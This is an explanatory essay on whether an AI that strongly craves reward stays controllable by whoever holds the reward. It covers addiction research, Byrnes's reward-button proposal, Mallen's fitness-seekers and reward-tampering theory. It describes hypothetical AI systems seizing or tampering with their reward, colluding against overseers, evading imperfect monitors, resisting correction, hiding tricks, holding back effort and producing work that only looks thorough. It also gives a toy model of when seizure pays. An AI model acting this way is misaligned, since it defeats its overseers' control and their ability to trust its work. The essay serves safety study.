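# Can a strongly reward-hungry agent stay controllable by whoever holds the reward?

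## What reward hunger is, and when earning a reward beats taking it

Reward hunger, or craving, is how strongly one reward motivates an agent relative to its other motivations. The agent may be a rat, a person or an AI system. The reward holder, whoever decides when the reward arrives, can direct a strongly reward-hungry agent by promising or withholding the reward. But the craving also gives the agent a reason to take over the supply by force, theft, tampering or manipulation of the holder. Which effect is stronger is a question in AI safety, and much of the relevant evidence comes from older research on addiction, brain stimulation and impatience.

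In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes describes programmers who connect the reward of an artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking) to a physical button that only they may press. They give the system a few presses, like hits of an addictive drug, and let it watch the button by video so that it learns what comes just before the reward. They can then get it to work by promising more presses. Byrnes imagines giving the system a bank account with $100,000 in it and offering to press the button once he can withdraw $1 billion, after waiting a year to check for law-breaking. A system that cares only about the press has good reason to earn the money honestly as long as it cannot take control of the button or of him. Once it can, Byrnes expects the same desire to lead it to take the button, and he calls the whole plan terrible.

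### Reward without wanting

The story depends on the system wanting the press, but neither psychology nor reinforcement learning defines reward in a way that requires wanting. For psychologists who study animal learning, a reward is an event that reinforces the behaviour before it, meaning that the behaviour becomes more frequent. For example, a rat that gets a food pellet after pressing a lever presses it more often. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a reward is a number. After each action, the agent receives this number and a new situation from its surroundings, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions leading to larger total rewards become more likely.

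Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe two experiments on whether rats keep working for a reward they no longer want. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third such session, none of the injected rats would eat the pellets. When the lever was returned, disconnected from the dispenser, these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them sick. The usual explanation is that they had been pressing to get pellets and no longer wanted them. In 1982 Adams repeated the experiment with rats that had made either 100 or 500 rewarded presses. Making the pellets nauseating sharply reduced pressing in the rats with less training but had little effect on the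 overtrained rats, which if anything pressed more vigorously.

Sutton and Barto read this as a habit that had outlived its purpose. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) points out that a compulsive motivation could also keep an animal responding after its goal has lost its value. Either way, the number of lever presses does not show what the animal is seeking.

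Machines, too, can be trained by reward without wanting it. In many learning algorithms, the signal that changes the agent is a prediction error, which is roughly how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected. A reward that the agent fully predicted therefore changes nothing, however large it is. Reward is used to change the agent during training, but the trained agent need not represent it. For instance, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does not class this agent as a reward-seeker, because a system can collect high reward without representing reward. Whether today's large trained models want their reward is disputed.

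Byrnes argues that wanting him to press the button is different from wanting the reward itself, just as wanting dinner is different from wanting the brain signal that dinner produces. The difference probably affects what the agent would try to take. An agent that wanted the reward number might be content to alter a file, whereas one that wanted the button pressed would need control of the button or the person who presses it.

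### Wanting and liking

An agent can really want a reward without enjoying it. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives, and wanting is what makes an agent pursue it. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues assumed the two went together. Most neuroscientists then thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. His group at Michigan tested this on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should have stopped licking their lips at sweet tastes.

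Experiments on rats give strong evidence that the brain can produce the pull of a reward and the pleasure of it separately, at least for food. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they showed normal signs of liking when an experimenter infused a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without making them like it more.

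The evidence in people relies more on self-report. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low intravenous dose of the drug and another for salt water. The dose was too weak to produce any feeling or any measurable effect on the heart, and the users said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more, while often insisting that they were sampling the two equally. Opioid users did something similar for a small dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo. Robinson and Berridge conclude that people can pursue a drug without consciously enjoying or wanting it. A sceptic could reply that the users felt slight pleasure without noticing it, which self-reports cannot rule out.

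Not every neuroscientist accepts such a sharp split. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls argues that a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works to reach it and the emotion it feels on getting there. This would be a simple way for evolution to link seeking and enjoyment, and an animal that enjoyed food but never sought it would starve. But the argument concerns how the two are normally joined, and the dopamine-depleted rats show that damage can separate them.

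Control through reward depends on whether the agent wants the reward. Threatening to withhold a drug influences a user who will work for it, whether or not they enjoy it. So we don't need to decide whether a machine can feel pleasure before asking whether someone who holds the reward could steer a reward-hungry AI system.

### How much, how soon, and how much is enough

An agent can crave reward intensely, be unable to wait for it, or never have enough of it. The phrase "strongly reward-hungry" suggests all three, but an agent can have one without the others.

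Researchers on addiction and overeating treat craving and impatience as distinct. In *Food Cue Reactivity Meets the Reinforcer Pathology Model*, excessive valuation of a food or drug involves two processes: a valuation that stays high even when the price rises, and steep discounting, in which a reward rapidly loses value as its delivery is delayed. In a weight-loss programme described in *Food reward sensitivity, impulsivity, and weight change*, participants' scores on a scale of sensitivity to food reward correlated only weakly with their discounting of delayed money (0.23 for $100 and 0.20 for $1,000), and neither correlation was statistically significant. Sensitivity to food reward was therefore a poor guide to a participant's patience with money. That does not prove the traits independent, and discounting of money may differ from discounting of food.

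An agent can also crave one reward more strongly than another and be satisfied with less of it. In *A common limiter circuit for opioid choice and relapse*, 27 rats worked for heroin and for food as the effort required for each increased. Their demand for heroin held up much better than their demand for food. When both required little effort, however, the rats responded more for food than for heroin.

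Behavioural economists use "intensity of demand" for consumption at a low price, and "breakpoint" for the price at which consumption stops. Reward hunger is closer to breakpoint, since it concerns how much else the agent will give up. However, *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* cites reviews in which the severity of human dependence was more consistently associated with intensity of demand than with breakpoint, in tasks where people stated what they would hypothetically buy.

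### What there is to seize

The reward channel is everything between the holder's decision and the reward's arrival. In Byrnes's case it includes the button and the wiring. In other cases it may be a drug pump, a program that grades answers, a file that stores scores, or the holder's own judgement, which an agent could corrupt with flattery or lies.

Standard theory leaves out the possibility that an agent seizes this channel. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter that sets up the formal problem, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent and beyond its power to change arbitrarily, because this computation defines the task. The agent may know everything about how the reward works and still be unable to alter it. This convention is sensible for teaching a program to play chess, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent can't take control of a real reward button.

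*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward process with a program that computes the reward, a mechanism that gives the program information about the world, and sometimes a way for the user to update the program. The paper defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on this process, such as rewriting the program or feeding it false information. In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which permanently sets the reward to the maximum. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which is whatever the agent receives. An agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning a goal that serves as a means to another, when it can tamper and doing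 so would raise the observed reward.

Reward hacking leaves the reward channel alone. The CoastRunners agent exploited a flaw in what the game rewarded without changing how it kept score. Usage varies, however. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat manipulation of the measurement, which they call wireheading, as a subset of reward hacking, while Everitt and colleagues exclude the gaming of a reward function from tampering. Keeping the terms apart is useful because, as Africa and Ting point out, the remedies differ. A designer can address hacking with a reward that better captures the task, but preventing tampering requires an arrangement in which the agent cannot control the signal. Their example of the danger is a language model that receives its own grades as its reward, so it can write nonsense and give itself full marks.

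### A simple model of earning and taking

The model that follows is an illustration. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured them in any agent.

An agent that cooperates earns a reward of r at every step. It can instead attempt a seizure, which succeeds with probability p. Success brings R at every step from then on, and failure ends all reward for good. To compare these streams one needs a discount factor, g, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. (The textbook calls it the discount rate.) With g = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 a step after that. An endless stream of such rewards adds up to 1/(1 − g), which in this case is 10. Cooperation is therefore worth r/(1 − g), and an attempt at seizure is worth pR/(1 − g) on average. The attempt is better or worse than cooperation by

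(pR − r)/(1 − g).

Two more quantities turn this into a decision. The weight w measures the agent's craving and multiplies the whole difference. The cost c collects every other motive against seizing, such as goals that an attempt would spoil, loyalty to the holder, or a trained aversion to breaking rules. The agent seizes when

w(pR − r)/(1 − g) > c.

Let r = 1, R = 10, g = 0.9 and c = 20, and suppose that the channel is well guarded, so that p = 0.05. An attempt yields an average of 0.5 per step, while cooperation yields 1. The agent would lose 5 by trying at w = 1 and 15 at w = 3, so a stronger craving for reward gives this agent more reason to cooperate.

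Suppose instead that p = 0.2. A one-in-five chance at the prize still averages 2 per step, twice the reward for cooperating. At w = 1 the attempt gains 10, less than the 20 that the agent's other motives count against it, so the agent keeps cooperating. At w = 3 the attempt gains 30, so the agent tries to seize the prize. The guards, the reward for cooperating and the prize are the same in both cases, and only the agent's reward hunger, w, differs. The switch happens at w = 2, where the gain equals 20.

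| Chance of success, p | Gain from an attempt at w = 1 | Gain from an attempt at w = 3 | What the agent does when c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | −15 | Cooperates at both levels of craving |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Cooperates at both |
| 0.20 | 10 | 30 | Cooperates at w = 1, seizes at w = 3 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 90 | Seizes at both |

Craving amplifies the agent's preference for whichever option already has the higher expected reward. Earning and taking are equal in expected reward when the chance of success is p = r/R, here 0.1, and craving doesn't change that. Above 0.1, the agent's other motives can still stop it from trying to take the reward, but stronger craving weakens that restraint. At w = 1 the agent needs a chance of success above 0.3 before it will try. At w = 3 it needs about 0.17, and as w grows the threshold approaches 0.1. The strength of the craving matters only relative to these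 other motives, so an agent with none (c = 0) would have a threshold of 0.1 however strong its craving.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* observes that a hungry dog works harder for a treat when obedience is the best way to get food, but is much less inclined to help when the trainer cannot see it or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby.

Patience enters the formula through g, and a lower g shrinks the stakes on both sides. The amount of reward that would be enough for the agent enters through R, because the model treats a reward of 10 as ten times as good as a reward of 1. If the agent had no use for more than 2 per step, the prize would be worth only 2 to it, and the dividing line would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. At p = 0.2, a strong craving would then count in favour of cooperation again.

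Africa and Ting prove that manipulating the measurement beats honest work at every discount factor below 1, assuming that the agent can always manipulate it, that manipulation is certain to yield the highest possible reward, and that honest work always yields less. The proof is sound, but the result depends largely on these assumptions, which describe the extreme case of p = 1 (an unguarded channel) and c = 0 (an agent with no other motives). If the holder keeps the button behind a locked door, the question is how far p falls below 1, and for how long.

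### What the model leaves out

Real agents misjudge their chances, and they act on the p they believe in, not the true one. The stronger an agent's craving, the smaller the overestimate needed to trigger an attempt. If the true chance is 0.05, an agent at w = 1 must believe it is 0.3 before it attempts a seizure, while an agent at w = 3 need only believe it is 0.17. The attempt will probably fail and the agent will lose everything, but the holder can still be harmed.

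The model also assumes an agent that compares plans. Adams's overtrained rats would fit it badly, since an animal that presses out of habit may keep pressing when a better route to the food opens up or the food is no longer worth having. The agent in the model also cannot wait. A more calculating agent might cooperate at p = 0.05 until the guards grew careless.

The model also leaves out distrust of the holder, a more serious omission, because it treats r as certain. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Byrnes reprints, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI system would reasonably worry that its operator might change his mind, raise the standard, fail to notice good work or become incapacitated. Such doubts lower the value of cooperating. If the agent at p = 0.05 expects to receive fewer than half of its promised rewards, attempting seizure is worth more to it than cooperating,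 and its craving starts to push it toward seizure. Byrnes therefore advises anyone who tries the scheme to build a record of pressing the button whenever they said they would.

Finally, w can change over time. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated, intermittent use of a drug can make the brain's wanting system more reactive for months or years, whether or not the user likes the drug any better. Wanting also varies with circumstances. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until the landing is near. These findings concern drugs in animals and people, and only some individuals are susceptible, so they don't justify assuming the same of an AI system. But if an agent's wanting does grow with exposure, an agent at p = 0.2 and w = 1 would cooperate, and the holder's rewards for that cooperation might raise w past 2.

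## The case that craving gives the reward holder control

To get useful work from an AI system that doesn't share your aims, you have to offer it enough in return. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why this is hard in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025). A system that far outmatches humanity needs little that people can offer. With a weaker system, people still have to find out what it wants, tie the reward to cooperation so that rebellion doesn't earn it too, convince the system that they will deliver the reward, and offer enough to motivate it without giving more than the work is worth.

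Most of this is easy with an agent that craves a single reward. The holder knows what the agent wants because the holder made it want that. Pressing a button or entering a high score takes almost no effort, so the holder can reward the agent generously. The holder can also wait for good work before giving the reward, and an agent that has been rewarded many times has grounds to expect it again. Craving doesn't help with Carlsmith's first difficulty, however, because an agent strong enough to take the reward doesn't need the holder. The case for control is therefore strongest for agents that cannot yet take the reward themselves.

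### Making an agent want the button

Byrnes considers a machine that learns a model of the world, makes plans with it, and judges each plan with a value function, a learned estimate of how good the results would be. He thinks the human brain works roughly this way. A reward changes the value function, which then guides later plans. *Reward button alignment* explains how programmers could make the value function rate a press of the button most highly.

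The system has to see a few actual presses, because telling it about the button would change what it knows but not what it values. The programmers must also keep rival drives, such as curiosity, too weak to outweigh its desire for button presses. Byrnes suggests they could switch these drives off and reset the value function to zero before the first press. By then the system should understand the world fairly well, perhaps from watching YouTube videos in an isolated training environment. Finally, the programmers need a record of keeping their promises.

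Researchers often worry that a trained system will want something other than what its trainers meant to reward. Byrnes shares this worry about abstract goals such as helpfulness, which are hard to pick out from everything else that happens before a reward, but a button press is much easier to pick out. One reader of his post objected that human addicts often want to be rid of their craving or to find a better drug. Byrnes replied that people want to be rid of a craving because it frustrates their other drives, which his recipe removes. As for a better drug, a system that came to like other red buttons would soon lose interest because pressing them brought no reward.

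The second half of that reply works only if the system keeps learning while it is in use, as Byrnes assumes. A system that stopped learning before it was deployed could keep its mistaken preference for red buttons indefinitely. Byrnes also argues for the whole recipe from how brains and certain algorithms learn, and reports no experiment that tried it.

If control through reward did work, the holder would not need to train the agent separately for each job. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, needed millions of rewards to become good at Go, but Byrnes argues that this is a limitation of AlphaZero. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can work out how to book another table and which bus to take there during roadworks. A trainer who wants a dog to walk on its hind legs has to reward each step towards that behavior, because the dog can't understand an offer of a treat. An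 AI system can understand an offer, so the holder would only have to describe the job and promise to press the reward button.

### Why the billion dollars might be honest money

The $1 billion example shows that the holder doesn't need to understand the business the system builds or follow its decisions. Byrnes only has to check whether he can withdraw the money, then hire competent lawyers and accountants to investigate how the system made it. The year's wait gives the police and the public time to discover anything the lawyers missed.

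He also reserves the right to decide what counts as misconduct, and tells the system to ask in advance if it is unsure what he would decide. This turns the craving to his advantage, because a system that badly wants the press has a strong reason to find out what he would object to. It would lose the reward if it guessed and proved wrong a year later. In the earlier model, this agent's chance of successful seizure is 0.05, and the more it craves the reward, the more careful it should be.

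The system in this example does honest work only to get the button pressed. Another reader compared it to an employee who does a boring job for money and would rather have the money without the job, and suggested that it would be safer to reward a system directly for its tasks, so that it came to value the tasks themselves. Byrnes agrees that this would be much better if it worked, but thinks it is harder than the reader supposed. He considers a version with the button out of sight, in which the system sends an email and the programmers pause it while they read and score the email. The reward arrives as the system resumes, so sending a good email feels satisfying, as food does to a hungry person. He expects such a system to learn to value seeming to do the task, and to learn that getting caught is bad rather than misbehaving. If he is right, hiding the button would deprive the holder of a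 clear means of bargaining without making the system trustworthy.

Byrnes still thinks the plan is terrible in the long run and would like people to abandon this whole line of thinking. He concedes that a system able to make $1 billion on its own could probably also get control of the button or of him, and suggests a smaller job, such as writing a successful app. He expects any security around the button to fail eventually. He also suspects the plan is cruel, since it resembles getting a person addicted to a drug and offering a dose only when they obey. But he wonders whether a machine could want the button without suffering much when nobody presses it.

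### Small wants and short horizons

A commenter on Byrnes's post thought that training AI systems to seek reward might help for a while, because it could make them less likely to scheme for long-term ends. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, develops a similar argument at length in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). His "fitness-seekers" are AI systems whose main misaligned motive is to do well in training and evaluation. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker. In OpenAI's usage, this is a system that forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

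Schemers are AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing a large, long-term goal that eventually requires disempowering humanity. Mallen considers fitness-seekers notably safer than schemers, for three reasons.

The first is their lack of ambition. A reward-seeker wants a high score, which its developers can easily provide, whereas a schemer may want the whole world's resources, which nobody can hand over and stay in charge. Mallen thinks many fitness-seekers would not take a substantial risk of losing what they already have in order to get more. As in the earlier model, an agent that is easily satisfied needs a much better chance of success before trying to seize control is worthwhile.

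Reward-seekers are also selfish. A pure reward-seeker cares only about its reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity over which an AI system's reward is added up in training. Two copies working on different episodes therefore share no goal, and one would readily report the other's misconduct if the report earned it reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, adds that the length of the episode matters a great deal. A system that expects its reward right after finishing one small piece of work has little time to disempower anyone. If it regards months of work across a company as a single episode, a takeover becomes a more plausible way to get a high score. Mallen therefore suggests that companies could give such systems small assignments, such as improving one part of a training method on a limited budget, instead of asking them to advance AI in general.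 This would make coordination worse, much as in a human bureaucracy.

Finally, fitness-seekers are likely to be noticeable at first. A schemer can behave well for years while it waits for a good opportunity, whereas a reward-seeker's only opportunity is the current episode, and it may not care what happens to it afterwards. Mallen proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside an isolated environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker that believed the offer would do so, even if it knew the developers might then decide not to release it.

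These properties are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's example. An agent that will work for a press more than a year away is patient, but Mallen's selfish reward-seeker cares about nothing after the episode ends. To interest it in the $1 billion, the holder would have to extend the episode until the checks are finished, which would also give the agent over a year to plan a seizure. Someone who wants long projects from a reward-hungry agent has to give up some of the safety that comes from its short horizon.

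The ability to notice a problem is a real advantage, but it also depends on the developers responding well, and careless training could destroy it. A system might refuse to believe that an honest test was honest, and training it not to fail such tests might only make it more suspicious. The training might also produce what Mallen calls an influence-seeker, which wants above all to be the system that the developers keep and use. It would turn down the maximum reward in an honest test to avoid being replaced. Mallen thinks that developers in a race might have to choose between using a visibly misaligned system, training away the warning signs, and falling behind.

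### Changing the job with a few examples

Mallen gives another reason to think reward-seekers are controllable, similar to Byrnes's point about dogs and language. Suppose developers want a system to put more effort into finding flaws in its own research. A system with fixed habits might need a lot of retraining. A reward-seeker already wants to do whatever scores well, so it mainly needs to learn that the scoring has changed and can then work out what to do. Mallen expects a small amount of training to be enough. If the system trusts what its developers tell it, they may be able to skip new training and just describe the new reward in its instructions.

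This is a prediction, and the evidence for it is thin. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list Apollo Research published in 2026, opens with the question of whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align. According to the list, the strongest case for expecting such a model to resist correction applies to one that seeks reward as a means, reasoning that it should please its overseers now so it can achieve another aim later. This model might follow each new description of the reward perfectly while keeping that other aim. Its quick response to a change in scoring would show that it could be steered for now, but would reveal little about what it would do once it no longer needed the reward.

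### Anyone who can pay gets the same control

A reward that is very easy for the holder to provide may also be very easy for a rival to provide. Mallen worries that another company, a government or a misaligned AI system could promise a fitness-seeker whatever it wants in return for help against its developers. For example, most copies of a system might care only about their own scores, while one copy acquires a more ambitious goal. That copy could offer the others high rewards for helping it take over. Mallen thinks they would probably believe the offer as long as the takeover looked feasible, because the rewards would be so easy to deliver afterwards.

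The earlier model covers this case with little change. Suppose the holder gives a reward of 1 per step and a rival promises 10. The agent believes there is a one-in-five chance that the rival will win and keep its promise, and expects no further reward otherwise, so the rival's offer is worth 2 per step on average. With the same discount factor and other motives as before, the agent stays loyal at w = 1 and changes sides at w = 3. To change sides, the agent only needs to believe that somebody else can break into the reward channel, even if it can't do so itself.

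The rival might not have to make an offer. Whoever ends up in power could later reward the AI systems whose actions had helped, and a system that foresaw this might start serving the likely winner. Mallen calls this plausible but quite uncertain. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* (2026) sets out what it would require. The system would need to understand the world and the other actors in it very well. It would have to work out that an outside party might control its reward, what that party would want, and how to do it without its developer noticing. It would also have to care about reward beyond the current episode.

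That last requirement gives defenders of control their best reply, because a system that cares only about the current episode has no use for a reward that arrives after it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) argues that training often works against longer-range motives. In its example, a model completes a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for an honest account of what it did. A model concerned about future rewards might conceal a trick that had raised its score, so that the developers wouldn't stop it. It would then score worse on the confession than a model that cared only about the confession, and training would tend to favour the latter. However, the model concerned about future rewards might learn to hide that motive during training instead of losing it. *Secret loyalties* also points out that training does nothing to discourage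 serving a distant source of reward when doing so doesn't reduce immediate reward.

A rival must also convince the AI system that its offer is real. In *Making Credible Deals With AI* (2026), Ram Potham observes that even an honest developer will find this hard, because the system knows that the developer controls its training data and everything it reads while working. A signed contract might be a forgery made for a test. Rivals should face the same suspicion, since a wary system could mistake a stranger's tempting offer for one of its developer's tests. But this suspicion protects the developer less as the system gets better at telling real offers from staged ones.

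A rival must also be able to deliver what the agent craves. Someone without access to Byrnes's button can't press it, but anyone able to produce a high score could win over an agent that wanted a high score of any kind. Bostrom's proposal to reward an AI system with secret number sequences that nobody can forge also relies on only the holder being able to supply the reward. It is hard to make a craving this specific, though. Byrnes is unsure whether his system would want a human finger to press the button or would accept a robot's.

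Mallen's main remedy in training is to make systems respond only to their developers' incentives. In one version, several copies of a system would be trained in situations that look identical, but with rewards designed by different people. The developers would deploy only the copy trained on their own rewards, and would make sure the system knew about this arrangement. The aim is presumably for the deployed copy to treat its developers' rewards as the ones that count, even when it can't tell from the situation whose rewards they are. Developers could also write this principle into the document that describes how the system should behave, or train the system on invented cases in which an outsider offers to pay it. Mallen also suggests giving the system so much reward that rivals have little to add, though this has its own difficulties.

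Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) takes the idea further by suggesting that, if flawed training is going to produce some undesirable motive anyway, developers might prepare a fairly harmless one for it to reinforce. Mallen would want this motive to be easy to satisfy, stable when the system reflects on it, trusting of developers' descriptions of the reward, and indifferent to rewards offered by distant parties. An early test, *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026), found that the approach could reduce reward hacking when the model was in use. Without a warm start, meaning some preparatory training, the model hacked as much in use as it had in training. The result is encouraging about reward hacking, but it is not evidence that a model would turn down a rival's offer.

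### The holder gets what the holder can check

Even without rivals, the holder can control the agent only as far as he can judge its work. Byrnes considers asking his system for a plan to make advanced AI safe, but whether the plan would work is harder to check than whether he has received $1 billion. The system might convince him with a plan that was wrong, since leading researchers already disagree strongly about what a good plan would look like. He suggests having two copies argue for and against a plan, and pressing the reward button for the more convincing one. But both copies would gain from getting control of the buttons, so he expects them to cooperate against him. He concludes that the idea isn't crazy but still won't work, because tricking someone into letting the system onto the internet is probably easier than solving the safety problem.

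Mallen calls the results of this weakness "Potemkin work", after the villages that were only façades. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check. In AI safety research, where mistakes can stay hidden for a long time, it could produce reports that look thorough but leave out the most serious problem. Research on making AI more capable is less affected, because experiments soon show whether a model has improved. Reward-hungry systems might therefore speed up AI development much more than they make it safer, and give developers false confidence in their plans. Mallen thinks this could be the biggest drawback of fitness-seeking.

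He acknowledges that a system can do sloppy work for other reasons. It may never have had useful feedback on hard-to-check tasks, and so would do them badly even if it sincerely tried. And people who hope AI development will slow down, so that humans can do the necessary research themselves, might welcome some sloppiness because it gives them more time. But neither point supports the claim that craving brings control. A strong desire for the reward makes the agent try harder at whatever earns it, and on a task that nobody can judge properly, appearing to succeed may be enough to earn it.

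Safety rules raise the same problem. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent earns 10 for the mission if it breaks the rule and 6 if it doesn't, and loses 20 if caught. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, breaking the rule earns 8 on average, which is more than obeying does. Obeying earns more only when the monitor catches more than one in five. Baum argues that such training can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people want, and that further training can make it better at evading the monitor.

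The holder may not know how much to ask of the agent. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the economics of incentives to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. In their framework, an agent can conceal an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. Excellent work therefore proves that the agent was capable of it, but mediocre work reveals little about what the agent can do. A reward-hungry agent might hold back if it expected a brilliant result to raise the standard for its next reward, so the holder has to reward it for being honest about its abilities as well as for obeying.

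According to Mallen, the most direct remedy is to improve the reward signal, especially towards the end of training and in fields such as safety research. Developers might, for example, have experts spend weeks looking for faults in a small number of research reports, then reward the system based on what they found. The system would still seek reward, but the reward would more closely match what the developers needed. If reward-seekers adapt quickly, a few carefully judged examples could have a large effect.

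Honest descriptions of the reward could extend that effect to new tasks. Mallen recommends that developers reserve a section of a system's instructions for statements about how they will score its work, and never lie in that section. Once the system has learned to trust these statements, developers might be tempted to lie, for example by claiming that experts will examine a report nobody will read. Mallen expects advanced systems to keep learning while they are in use, and so to eventually discover such lies and stop believing the statements. Even if developers are honest, a reward-seeker can learn from an accurate description of weak checking how much it can get away with.

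Developers could instead wait to see how the work turns out before rewarding it, as Byrnes does with his year of checks. For systems that don't care about rewards so far off, Mallen suggests a chain of forecasts. Soon after the work is done, the developers would predict how it will eventually turn out and reward it according to that prediction. They would score that prediction against a slightly later one, and so on until the real outcome is known. This ties the reward to a distant result while keeping the wait at each step short. Mallen warns that this might make a system more responsive to long-term incentives from people other than its developers, and that a system that learned to game the long-term measurements could do more damage. He would therefore keep such rewards to a minority of the total.

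## The case that a capable reward seeker takes over its reward

All these ways of steering an agent assume that it gets its reward only when the holder decides. Since 2011, several theorists have argued that a capable enough agent would seize control of its reward. In their view, this requires no malfunction, because it follows from being good at getting reward.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite everything that reaches its senses, including its reward. The LessWrong entry *Delusion box* explains that a reinforcement-learning agent values situations purely by its inputs. It would therefore give itself whatever input yields the maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the world outside.

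An agent that feeds itself a false reward signal may still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and alter the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. Under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaved exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive. The false signal already gave it the maximum reward at every step, so it could lose reward only if something interfered with its program. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected, presumably because an agent learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

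### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Ring and Orseau's agents are idealised, and a designer can't tell from their result which part of a system creates the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues look for that part with causal influence diagrams, which show a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are the rewards it tries to maximise, and round nodes are the other relevant variables. A solid arrow means one node can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

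An agent can gain by tampering with something only if, in a causal diagram, a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. Such a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive to tamper, because the effect along it might be zero.

Their main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about. The designer wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. At each step the agent receives

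D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area).

Two squares of the grid hold the numbers D and K. Each number is either 1 or −1 and flips sign when the agent steps on its square. The designer intends D to be 1 and K to be −1, but they start reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks. A user stands on another square and sets both numbers correctly if the agent passes.

The designer hopes that the agent will pass the user and then collect diamonds, earning a reward of 1 per step for each. But an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent gets more reward by setting both stored numbers to 1. It can keep away from the user, step once on the square that holds D, and push everything it finds into the goal area. A diamond and a rock then earn it 2 per step, although the intended reward is 0. In the diagram, a chain of arrows runs from the agent's first action through the stored numbers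 to its later rewards. The designer wanted the agent to affect its rewards only through the positions of the rocks and diamonds.

The incentive disappears if the reward program already gives the maximum in every situation, but then the agent also has no reason to collect diamonds.

### Designs that remove the incentive

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, an agent that scores every future situation with the reward program it has now. An ordinary agent instead predicts the score each situation will get from whatever program is running at that time. Schmidhuber's agent would gain nothing by rewriting its program, since it would judge the results by the old one.

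Once someone changes the program, the agent will act on the new one, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for this. An agent that plans for the change has a reason to protect its present program. On the grid, it avoids the user and the two numbers, and collects rocks indefinitely. It doesn't tamper to raise its score, but its designer can't correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a version that plans as if it would make all its later choices by its present program. This agent has no reason to seek out or avoid the user. It gets corrected on its way and then collects diamonds as intended.

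This guarantee holds only if the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward depends only on the state of the world. If others could read the program, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

Another approach is to have the agent treat the user's wishes as a fact it can't change, and treat corrections as evidence about them. On the grid, such an agent goes to the user first, to find out what to collect. However, the designer has to specify in advance how corrections relate to wishes, and a mistake could lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction. The agent might also go too far to get information, for example by interrogating the user by force. Alternatively, the agent could adopt the reward program that the user would have installed if the agent had followed some harmless fixed plan, such as walking up to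 the user and staying there. It might then ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that plan.

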